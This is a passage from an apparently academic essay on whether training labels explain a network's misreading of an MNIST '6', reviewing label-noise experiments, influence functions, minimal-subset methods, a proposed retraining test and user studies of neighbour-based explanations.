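| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

After five epochs of training with 20% of the labels wrong, the network output the true class for 96% of the wrongly labelled training images. It began to fit the wrong labels after about ten epochs and had fitted half of them by the 18th. The network would therefore have seemed to tolerate wrong labels at the sixth epoch but to memorise them at the 200th.

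The balance of pulls suggests why the network fits wrong labels later. Once the pulls of similar images cancel, the network can reduce its loss further only by using details that separate a wrongly labelled image from the correctly labelled ones around it. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took one "0" and one "1" from MNIST, made thousands of copies with random variations in the pixels, and reversed some of the labels. When the variations were slight, the network could not fit the wrong labels. With larger variations it could, because each copy had details of its own. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a related finding by Li and colleagues that a network's weights must move far from their starting values before it fits wrong labels.

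The network's final error rates are close to those of a one-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest training example. If that example always truly belonged to the query's class, the rule's error rate would equal the share of wrong labels. With 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of labels wrong, the network's final error rates were 14.5%, 34.1%, 57.0% and 80.0%. So the network behaved rather like a vote among many neighbours early in training, and rather like the one-neighbour rule by the end. This is only an analogy, but it shows how a few labels could matter in a network that tolerates thousands of wrong ones.

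Patterned label errors can cause the network to give wrong answers before it memorises anything. In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes replaced 40% of the labels with the next digit up. After one epoch, the network output the assigned wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images. The rate expected by chance was 19%, because the errors had already shifted the network's answer to the next digit for groups of similar images in each class, including correctly labelled ones.

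Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions because they used a simple network without convolutional layers and added the label noise artificially. MNIST's real labels also contain far fewer errors. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network's final accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the original labels. If the loss of accuracy were proportional to the number of wrong labels, the 60 to 90 that MNIST's training set probably contains would cause between six and ten mistakes on 10,000 test digits, out of about 150 for this network. This estimate is crude because real errors cluster, but it makes wrong training labels an unlikely cause of any one mistake unless there is further evidence.

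### How far a fitted label reaches

A network that fits a wrong label outputs the wrong class for that training image. Premise 3 holds only if the network also does this for the query. For methods that predict from nearby training points, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) describe in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* a small "basin of attraction" around each wrongly labelled point, within which the classifier gives the wrong answer. As the training set grows, these basins appear throughout the input space, but the total share of inputs they cover shrinks towards zero. A classifier can therefore fit every wrong label and still be nearly as accurate as possible.

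The size of a basin depends on the method. Belkin and colleagues consider a triangle, and its equivalent in d dimensions, with a training point at each corner and one of those points wrongly labelled. The one-neighbour rule errs on about 1/d of the shape, while a method that blends the corners' labels smoothly errs on about 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, the same labelled points therefore cause errors on about 10% of the shape with the one-neighbour rule and 0.1% with the smoother method. Belkin and colleagues conjecture that neural networks resemble the smoother method but do not prove it, so we cannot tell from their theory whether the misread "6" was inside the basin of one of its neighbours.

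Sanyal and colleagues prove a result for any classifier that fits its training labels exactly, including neural networks. The result assumes that the images fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing only one true class, and that the label errors are random. With enough training data, nearly every ball will contain a wrongly labelled training image, which the classifier gets wrong because it fits the wrong label. Any two images in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker could cause any image in that ball to be misclassified by changing it by at most 2ρ. Halving the rate of wrong labels doubles the amount of data the theorem requires.

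The theorem is about deliberately altered images, and nobody altered the "6". Sanyal and colleagues note that a classifier could in principle be wrong at the mislabelled training images and right everywhere else. In their experiment with the two copied digits, the network made almost no mistakes on ordinary test images over a range of noise levels, even though an attacker could easily fool it. The altered images that fooled it were close to mislabelled training images. On the full MNIST set, wrong labels also increased the network's errors on attacked images much faster than its errors on ordinary ones. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem and reports that natural labelling errors left networks less vulnerable to attack than evenly spread errors did. One possible reason is that natural errors cluster, leaving most images with no wrong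 label nearby.

Networks also seem to fit MNIST's own wrong labels. Ordinary training fitted the wrong label in every example that Sanyal and colleagues show. So if the three neighbours of the "6" were sixes mislabelled as "0", the network would probably have learned to output "0" for them.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool, only partly prevents it from fitting wrong labels. The adversarially trained network fitted none of the wrong labels that Sanyal and colleagues show. But when they gave 15% of MNIST random labels, it failed to fit only 994 of those images, about a ninth of them.

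Adversarial training also left some unusual images with correct labels unfitted, which led to mistakes on similar test images. Sanyal and colleagues show test images that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not, each beside a very similar training image that the adversarially trained network had also failed to fit. They picked the pairs by hand, so the examples do not show how common this is. But if the three neighbours are cursive zeros, fitting their labels may have both helped the network read other cursive zeros and contributed to its mistake on the "6".

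## Testing whether the label was responsible

A label can change a network's answer for similar inputs, but the labels of the three zeros may not have changed its answer for the misread "6". Checking premise 3 requires changing the training data, retraining the network and comparing its new output for the query with the original output. A training example's influence on the query is how much the output changes when that example is changed.

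Networks start from random weights, so a single new network is not enough. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore define influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,q)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(q)=y_q]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(q)=y_q]$$

S is the training set, S∖i is the same set without example i, and y_q is the query's label. A is the training procedure, which produces a slightly different network h on each run. Suppose we train 100 networks with a certain zero in the data, and 20 of them correctly classify the query as "6". We then train another 100 without that zero, and 70 of them do. The zero's influence is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50, so including it makes the correct answer much less likely.

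To measure a label's influence, one keeps example i in the second training set but changes its label. Relabelling a zero as "6" removes an example that pulls the query towards "0" and adds one that pulls it towards "6". If the answer changes, the new label may have helped even though the old one did no harm.

### Near without influence, and influential without being near

Poché and colleagues treat influential examples as a separate kind of explanation from similar ones, because influential examples show how changing the training data would move the boundary between classes. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) gives cases where the influential examples and the similar ones differ.

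Koh and Liang separated MNIST's ones from its sevens with logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers. For such a model, a training image's estimated influence is the product of three factors: how badly the model fits the query, how badly it fits the training image, and how alike the two images are after accounting for the rest of the data. If the model already fits the training image well, the influence is close to zero even if the image is almost a copy of the query. They found many such training digits, which seemed influential until they included the second factor. That factor was small because the model had already learned the same thing from other images.

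The opposite case comes from a network that Koh and Liang trained to tell dogs from fish. It had already been trained on other photographs, and they trained only its last layer, with 900 images of each animal. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs, which a nearest-neighbour search would not have returned because the network represented them very differently from the fish. Koh and Liang only estimated the influence of these images, though, and do not report retraining the network without them.

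A third experiment is closer to the misread "6" because it explains a mistake. Koh and Liang used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Every label was correct, so strong influence from similar examples does not show that their labels are wrong.

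### Retraining on many subsets

The most obvious way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example, and estimating each influence with a standard deviation of σ, takes about n/σ² training runs, where n is the number of examples. For MNIST's 60,000 images and a σ of 0.1, that is six million runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Each image is then left out of the training data for about 30% of the networks, so the same set of networks can be used to estimate the influence of every image. They estimated a training image's influence on a query as the share of networks trained with the image that classify the query correctly, minus the share of networks trained without it that do.

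For MNIST they trained 4,000 networks, about 2,800 on data that included any given image and about 1,200 on data that left it out. With that many networks, the standard deviation of each estimate is less than 0.02. Each network took 30 passes through the data at about seven seconds per pass, so training all 4,000 would take roughly ten days on one graphics processor of the time.

The same calculation measures memorisation if the query is the training image itself. Suppose the data include a clear six labelled "0". Networks trained without it would almost always output "6" for it, while networks trained with it might almost always output "0". Its memorisation score would then be close to 1. Feldman and Zhang found that images with scores near 1 included ambiguous and unusual examples as well as mislabelled ones, so the score cannot distinguish a mislabelled six from a correctly labelled cursive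 zero.

They then searched for pairs of a training image and a test image in the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Data set | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
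| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Every MNIST test digit has nearest neighbours, but only 33 of the 10,000 depended this much on a memorised image of the same class. Feldman and Zhang attribute the low number to MNIST's many examples per class and the small variation among them. They also mention that other researchers had tried and failed to find influential pairs in MNIST. Feldman and Zhang think that leaving out one image at a time requires too many runs to give statistically reliable results.

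To check the estimates on CIFAR-100, researchers removed all the training images in the selected pairs at once. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, and this drop accounted for almost all of the loss of accuracy on the test set. So the selected training images did matter, mainly for the test images the method had linked them to.

The search could not have found a case like the misread "6", because the query and the three zeros have different labels. It also kept only training images that made the correct answer more likely, but premise 3 requires images that made it less likely. The 4,000 networks would also supply these harmful influences without further training. Feldman and Zhang released their computed values for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but mention no release for MNIST.

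They also tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its features fixed, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 training images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The features had already been trained on every image and label, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect on them. Any method that examines only the last layer may therefore miss most of a label's effect.

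### Influence functions

Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing an example without any retraining. They calculate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less in the loss, and extend this small change to a full removal. For a query q and a training example z, the estimated change in the query's loss is

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

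θ̂ and θ̂₋z are the weights after training with and without z. Each gradient, marked ∇, gives the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse makes the effect larger in directions where the loss curves less. If the result is positive, removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helping. To estimate the effect of changing z's label, one replaces ∇L(z) with the gradient under the old label minus the gradient under the new one.

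For a model with p weights, building and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is far too many for a large network. Koh and Liang avoid the inversion by using approximations, for which the number of operations grows only in proportion to np.

In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang compared their estimates of how removing a training image would change the loss on a misclassified MNIST digit with the results of actual retraining. This is the closest published check to the one premise 3 needs. With logistic regression, they removed each of the 500 most influential training images one at a time, and the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. With a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

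In the convolutional test, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing weights after each removal, so they measured only a shift in one network, not the result of a new training run. They also measured loss, which can rise or fall without changing the classifier's answer.

The formula may have a further weakness for labels that a network has memorised. If the network has learned to output "0" for a mislabelled six, the loss on that image is nearly zero at the end of training, and so is its gradient. The formula can then give the image almost no influence, even though a network trained without it might classify both the image and the query differently. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the estimates depend on the model changing little.

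Influence functions can still help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked each email by its estimated influence on its own loss. Someone who checked the emails in this order would have found the reversed labels sooner than someone who started with the highest losses or checked at random.

Koh and Liang also showed that a few training images can determine a network's answer. In the dog and fish data, an invisible change to the pixels of one of the 1,800 training images reversed the network's answer for 57% of 591 test images. Changing ten training images reversed all but one of the answers. But these were deliberate attacks on a small data set, and only the network's last layer was trained. Koh and Liang expect such attacks to be harder with more data, and MNIST has more than 30 times as many training images.

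### Doubts about the estimates in deep networks

The small network in Koh and Liang's test may have been a favourable case. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, tested the estimates on data sets from Iris to ImageNet. They were fairly accurate in small convolutional networks, including LeNet, but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet they were highly imprecise. Their accuracy also depended on the test example and on weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights.

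*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments, including the procedures researchers use to check the estimates. According to *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), it found that influence functions are less fragile than they had seemed. One argument is that retraining itself has random effects, so a low correlation between estimated and actual changes may not be due to errors in the estimates.

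That is a fair objection to using retraining as the test. If two networks trained on identical data differ by more than the effect of removing one image, a single retraining can't show whether an estimate is right. But the objection only weakens the evidence against the estimates, and doesn't show that they are accurate. The solution is to average over many retrainings, as Feldman and Zhang did. The dispute also matters less for the misread "6", because Kenny and Keane's digit network is much closer in size to LeNet than to ResNet-50.

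### Representer points and the misread antelopes

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide a network's class scores among its training examples. The division is exact if training included a penalty of strength λ on the last layer's weights and continued until the loss stopped improving. The scores for a query q are then

$$z(q)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\langle f_i,f_q\rangle,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}$$

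where f_i and f_q are the activations just before the class scores. With cross-entropy loss, α_i equals (e_y − p_i)/(2λn). These are the same factors as in the pull of a single training step, but measured only at the end of training. Each training image can again raise or lower a score.

On CIFAR-10, the method took about seven seconds to prepare the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per query, compared with 267 seconds per query for influence functions. Yeh and colleagues also found that influence functions gave every training image a value of exactly zero for more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried.

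But the division describes one finished network and doesn't show what would happen with other labels, because changing a label and retraining would alter all the α values and the features too. For a network that is already trained, Yeh and colleagues also fit the last layer to the network's own outputs instead of the recorded labels. A label then counts only to the extent that the network has learned to reproduce it.

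Yeh and colleagues' main example of a mistake comes from a set of animal photographs. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. These four had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" but also showed antelopes. They conclude that training on these labels led the network to reject "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside a larger animal.

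This is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. Images labelled "zebra" or "elephant" might explain a low score for "antelope", but not why "deer" came first. Yeh and colleagues do not say whether the 12 misclassified photographs show small antelopes beside larger animals. They also do not say whether the same four images lowered the antelope score for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If the images did, they cannot explain why the network got the other 12 wrong.

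As further support, Yeh and colleagues report that the network misclassified eight of the 863 antelopes in the training set, six of them as deer. We would also expect this if antelopes simply look like deer. Yeh and colleagues do not report retraining the network without the four images or with corrected labels, which would have been a much better test. The labels are also incomplete rather than wrong, since a photograph of a zebra and an antelope does show a zebra.

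### The smallest change that reverses the answer

Removing one example at a time can miss a joint effect. If any two of the three zeros are enough to produce the mistake, removing only one changes nothing, and each zero seems harmless by itself. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, therefore look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. In its basic form, their search has three steps:

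1. Use influence functions to estimate how much the removal of each training example would change the predicted probability for the query.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those that move the probability furthest towards the other class.
3. Add up the changes in this order until the total carries the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5.

An improved version repeats the search within the set it has found, to make that set smaller. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) applies the basic search to relabelling. Both papers then make the change and retrain the model to see whether the prediction reverses. The table gives their results, as percentages of test examples, for four two-class text tasks with word counts as features.

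| Task | Removal: set found | Removal: prediction reversed | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |

Yang, Xu and Yu state in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always reverse a prediction. But when they retrained the models, predictions reversed for between 39% and 87% of test examples across all their tasks. In MNIST, 2% of the training set is 1,200 images. The sets of examples to remove were often small, but their average size ranged from 134 to 569, depending on the task and features.

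Removing a single training example is sometimes enough to change a prediction. One review praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the model classified it as negative. According to Yang, Jain and Wallace, the prediction would have been positive without one training review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". That training review was correctly labeled negative, but it had little in common with the misclassified review beyond some striking words.

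Yang, Xu and Yu reversed 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in a collection of online posts, and the model then classified the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. Relabelling one post that they had mislabelled, "TRUTH NO LIE", would have corrected the mistake. The two have no words in common, although Yang, Xu and Yu describe such posts as closely resembling the misclassified sentences.

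In another test, researchers gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and recorded 90% of the reliable borrowers with tag X as defaulters. These false records made up an average of 60% of the set to be relabelled for misclassified applicants with tag X, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. The search therefore pointed towards the false labels, but many of the examples it returned had their original labels.

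All these results come from logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well, and neither paper tests deep networks. Yang, Jain and Wallace also note that several sets may each be enough to reverse a prediction, in which case no one set is the only cause. For example, the three zeros might be one such set, and three other zeros nearby another.

### Weights that add up, and examples that oppose

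Dong and colleagues give each training example a weight so that the weighted sum of the labels gives the prediction. They find the k nearest neighbours in one of the network's layers, give each a weight of 1/k, and give all other images a weight of zero. If seven of ten neighbours are labelled "0" and three are labelled "6", the result is 0.7 for "0" and 0.3 for "6". Relabelling three of the zeros as "6" would change this to 0.4 and 0.6, making the prediction "6".

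Dong and colleagues calculate exactly how each label affects the nearest-neighbour vote. They use the network to supply the features but do not retrain it with the new labels, so the vote could change to "6" while the network still outputs "0". For premise 3, the method therefore shows how the labels affect the nearest-neighbour twin, but not how they affected the network.

Nematov and colleagues propose AIDE, a method based on influence functions. It divides the most influential training examples into four groups, depending on whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches it. For a wrong prediction, it shows a few examples from each group, chosen to be influential, similar to the query and different from one another.

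For the misread "6", the supporting group with matching labels could contain the three zeros, if they turned out to be influential. The opposing group with other labels could contain sixes that pulled the query towards the correct answer, but Kenny and Keane's figure shows no such sixes. Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE on two-class datasets only, one of spam messages and one of photographs of dogs and fish.

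AIDE is partly a similarity search. After removing examples with little influence, it makes its final selection by giving similarity four times the weight of influence. Nematov and colleagues added similarity because unusual or mislabelled examples can influence so many predictions that they explain none of them very well.

### Similarity and influence compared

Some comparisons test only whether the selected example makes sense to a reader. For instance, Hanawa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the example comes from the right class. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) uses both and notes that, with C equally common classes, a randomly chosen example has a 1/C chance of passing each test, or 10% for ten classes.

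These tests are less suitable for measuring influence. If Koh and Liang's dog image did help the network recognise the fish, a method that ranked it first would be right about influence but fail the test. Koh and Liang also found a training "7" that made their model less certain about another "7". A passing score shows that an example is sensible to display, but it doesn't show that the example's label affected the answer.

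Retraining gives a fairer comparison. Yang, Xu and Yu ranked the training examples for 100 movie reviews by several measures, then altered the top examples and retrained the model. Two of the measures were based on gradient similarity, the kind that did best in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. The predicted probabilities changed most when the examples were chosen by Yang, Xu and Yu's own influence estimate. However, the paper describes the examples chosen by the other measures as relabelled in one place and removed in another. Relabelling would be expected to have more effect, so the advantage may come partly from the type of change.

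Similarity is still a good guide to which images to test. Feldman and Zhang found that the two images in a high-influence pair were usually very similar, and that most pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Strong influence therefore often comes with close similarity, at least for memorised images of the same class. But a very similar training image seldom has a strong influence. The three zeros are reasonable images to test, though their closeness alone is weak evidence that they were responsible.

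Datamodels, another method based on retraining, trains many networks on random subsets of the training data and learns to predict a query's result from the examples each subset contains. Nematov and colleagues object that it explains a whole family of networks and works poorly for ambiguous queries, on which the networks disagree. The same objection applies to any average over retrained networks, which can show how the training data affect the chance of a mistake but not fully why one particular network made it.

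### A retraining test for the misread "6"

No one seems to have published a retraining test of the original example, so the following is a proposal. It would train many copies of Kenny and Keane's network under four conditions:

- The three neighbours stay in the training set with the label "0".
- The three neighbours are absent.
- The three neighbours stay, but with the label "6".
- The three neighbours stay with the label "0", and three zeros chosen at random are absent.

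The result for each condition is the share of networks that read the query as "0". The last condition shows whether removing any three zeros would have the same effect, and it should use a new random three for each network. Runs with the same number should start from the same random weights and process the images in the same order in every condition. To keep the order the same, the "absent" images can stay in their batches with their loss multiplied by zero.

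With 1,000 networks per condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two shares would be at most about 4.4 percentage points. With 200, it would be about 10 points. 800 runs would take about two days on one processor at the speed Feldman and Zhang report for their MNIST networks. The table gives invented results and the interpretation each would support.

| Neighbours kept | Neighbours absent | Neighbours relabelled "6" | Random zeros absent | Reading |
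|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 90% | The three zeros were largely responsible for the mistake |
| 90% | 88% | 30% | 90% | The old labels did little, but three more sixes of this kind would have helped |
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 90% | The three zeros are similar to the query but had almost no influence on the answer |
| 15% | 14% | 12% | 15% | The original mistake depended mostly on chance in training |

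The second row shows why the test needs both removal and relabelling. Premise 3 would be true as stated, because giving the three zeros other labels would usually have changed the network's answer. But the network would have made the same mistake without the three zeros, so their labels do not explain the mistake.

The last row is a real possibility, since different training runs can produce networks that classify a difficult digit differently, and Kenny and Keane picked a digit that their network had misclassified. The first condition alone would show whether this happened, and it requires no change to the data.

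A result like the third row would not rule out the rest of the training set as the cause. There may be dozens of other cursive zeros close to the query, any three of which would have the same effect. The next step would be to remove the 10, 30 and then 100 nearest zeros, and to compare each removal with a separate control that removes the same number of random zeros. If the answer changed only after the 100 nearest were removed, cursive zeros as a group would be responsible, though the three in the figure would not be essential.

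Even the first row would not show that the three labels are wrong, because correctly labelled cursive zeros could have the same effect, as the children did in the hospital data. The test should therefore also count how many other test digits, especially cursive zeros, the networks read differently after relabelling. Relabelling could correct the "6" but make the networks misread several zeros.

One misread digit is also little evidence about the method in general. Feldman and Zhang's design could cover every misread digit at once, since each image is left out of training for about 30% of the networks. For a given query, about 108 of the 4,000 networks (2.7%) would be trained without any of its three neighbours, and about 1,370 with all three. That is enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between the two groups. The design would cover only removal, so the relabelling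 condition would still need its own training runs for each query.

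## What people conclude from the neighbours

Premise 4 is that the labels explain the mistake and that the mistake was reasonable. Retraining can show whether the labels were responsible. Whether the mistake looks reasonable depends on the viewer, so researchers have shown neighbours to people and recorded their judgements. These results may mean that seeing the neighbours helps people understand why the network went wrong, or that it makes a wrong answer look acceptable whatever its cause.

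### Mistakes that seem slightly less wrong

The most direct evidence comes from *Play MNIST For Me!*, in which Ford, Kenny and Keane ran two experiments with 349 people in total. They used MNIST digits that a network had misread and others it had read correctly. One group saw each digit with the network's answer and the three training images nearest to the digit, chosen by a twin system. The other group got no such explanation. Everyone then rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5.

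The average rating for misread digits was 1.62 without the neighbours and 1.82 with them in one experiment, and 1.24 without and 1.40 with them in the other. These differences are only 4% to 5% of the scale's range, and people in both groups still rated the mistakes as wrong. An average rise of 0.20 could mean that one rating in five went up by a point, or that one in twenty went from 1 to 5, in which case a few viewers accepted the mistake entirely.

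Ratings of correctly read digits did not reliably change, so the neighbours seem to affect only how people judge mistakes. But those ratings may have had no room to rise, since correct answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 when Ford and Keane later used MNIST digits with neighbours. In that case, an explanation that made every answer look a little better would also change only the ratings of mistakes.

The comparison may also be flawed. The paper mentions telling the neighbour group that the system had learned from numbers labelled by people, but doesn't mention telling the other group. If the other group wasn't told, this information alone could have made the neighbour group more forgiving, because it gave them someone else to blame.

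Ford, Kenny and Keane think viewers probably blamed the mistakes on mislabelled data, but did not test this. If they are right, viewers may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the neighbours, because wrong labels are rare in MNIST.

The neighbours had no effect on people's trust in the system, and trust fell as mistakes became more frequent. In the longer journal version, Kenny and colleagues reported three experiments with error rates from 3% to 60%. They again found that neighbours made mistakes seem "less incorrect" without improving trust, and that trust began to fall at an error rate of 3%. They also asked people how reasonable each answer was, which is closer to the wording of premise 4, but they do not report a separate effect of the neighbours on those ratings in their abstract.

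Viewers may have judged a single mistake more leniently, but they did not trust the network more. This is evidence against a strong version of the excuse reading.

### Digits that people cannot read

Anyone who can read a "6" can reject a classifier's answer of "0" without help. Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people can't read the digits. They showed 96 native English speakers digits from MNIST and from Kannada-MNIST, a similar data set in the script of a language spoken in southern India. Each set had 12 of the classifier's correct answers and nine of its mistakes, and every item came with three neighbours. Before each set, participants saw an average image of every digit, with its name, for comparison.

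| | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating, correct answers | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Correctness rating, mistakes | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct answers recognised | about 100% | 90% |
| Mistakes recognised | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, correct answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours, mistakes | 3.49 | 3.71 |

A mistake counted as recognised if the participant rated it 1 or 2. The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings of 3, because Ford and Keane count 1,144 ratings of correct MNIST answers, while 96 people rating 12 answers each would give 1,152. If they also left out neutral ratings of mistakes, participants accepted the wrong answer in 57% of the remaining ratings of misread Kannada digits. The average rating of 3.15, just above the midpoint, is consistent with this.

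Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help people spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their design cannot show this, because every participant saw neighbours. Participants recognised 43% of the mistakes, and they might have recognised fewer or more without the neighbours.

The helpfulness ratings are also a poor guide to whether the neighbours helped. People rated the neighbours most helpful for correct MNIST answers, where they needed no help. They gave slightly higher ratings for Kannada mistakes than for MNIST mistakes, though they caught far fewer of the Kannada mistakes. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful simply because they find the answer easy to confirm.

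A search by contributions nearly always returns neighbours labelled with the network's own answer. This matters for the method's usual intended uses, such as tumour images, because many viewers can't read the query image themselves and have little besides the neighbours to judge the answer by.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tried to make a network's mistakes on Kannada digits easier to see by choosing different training images to show. Their method builds a typical image of each class from the median brightness of every pixel and finds the regions that matter most to the network's predictions for that class. It then ranks the training images of the predicted class by how closely they match the typical image in those regions, and shows the viewer the top three.

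The ranking formula compares each candidate with the typical image and uses nothing about the query except its predicted class. If the method ranks the whole class, as Ford and Keane say in one place, every digit that the network classifies as a "4" gets the same three pictures. Elsewhere they say that an ordinary neighbour search selects the candidates first, in which case the pictures could differ.

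Ninety-eight people rated a classifier's readings of 36 Kannada digits, half of which were wrong. The group that saw ordinary neighbours gave the mistakes an average correctness rating of 2.83, and the group that saw typical examples gave them 2.49. The two groups rated the correct readings almost identically, at 4.35 and 4.33. The typical examples therefore made people more critical of the mistakes without making them noticeably more critical of the correct readings.

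The images that worked better were less like the query, at an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92 for ordinary neighbours. This fits the excuse reading fairly well, because the closest images of the wrong class best hide the mismatch between the query and that class. However, the study had no group that saw no examples, so ordinary neighbours may still be better than no examples.

For the misread "6", the method would probably show three plain, round zeros. The viewer would easily spot the mistake but wouldn't see that the training set contains zeros written like sixes, which is the only clue to the cause. Examples chosen to expose a mistake may be bad at explaining it, and vice versa.

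### Avocados, and digits that people repaired

Some evidence suggests that the neighbours help people understand the classifier. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) summarise an experiment by Cai and colleagues (2019) in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. In the experiment, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to identify. Some then saw similar drawings of the same object, such as other people's avocados, while others saw similar drawings of different objects, such as pears or potatoes. When the classifier was wrong, drawings of the same object raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system and how capable it was. Drawings of different objects did not, and neither kind had an effect when the classifier was right.

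Like the pears, the three zeros shown for the misread "6" come from a class the person did not intend. The helpful examples came from the class the person had tried to draw, so the nearest correctly labelled sixes might help a viewer more than the nearest zeros. Cai and colleagues suspected that the drawings of other objects failed because they were surprising. Delaney and colleagues add that some people saw examples from several classes at once, which may have confused them.

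The participants also knew what they had drawn, so no example could have persuaded them that a wrong answer was right. They rated their own understanding, and people can believe they understand something when they don't.

In their own experiment, Delaney and colleagues showed people no neighbours and asked them to explain the mistakes themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a network had misread, with both the network's answer and the correct one. The students had to edit each image to help the network label it correctly. Four computer methods did the same task. In a smaller pilot with drawings, five people edited 30 images. When the network mislabelled a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the computer methods altered a few scattered pixels.

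The students made larger changes than three of the four programs, even though the instructions asked half of them for the smallest possible change. Their digits also looked more like typical members of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the edits of each digit before making these comparisons. Averaging cannot exaggerate the size of the edits, because the average image is never farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it could make the digits seem more typical, since it smooths out individual quirks.

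These students treated a misread six as a six that needed to look more like other sixes. The twin system explains the same mistake by the query's resemblance to certain zeros. The two accounts are compatible, but people may not come up with the second themselves. The experiment can't show that people would ignore the training labels, though, because the students could only edit the image.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

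If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its outputs, including the wrong ones. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested this with 149 people and a program that decided whether photographs were about baseball. Participants classified each photograph themselves and then predicted the program's classification. They did this for three blocks of 20 photographs, with feedback after each one. The program classified 14 of the 20 correctly in every block. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

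| Block | Correct predictions out of 20: never saw neighbours | Correct predictions out of 20: saw neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 | Own classification correct: never saw neighbours | Own classification correct: saw neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | about 98% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | about 98% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | about 98% | 93.4% |

The neighbours clearly improved the predictions relative to the other group. But even after 40 photographs with neighbours or feedback, people scored barely above 14, which is what someone would have scored if they could recognise baseball and always assumed that the program was right.

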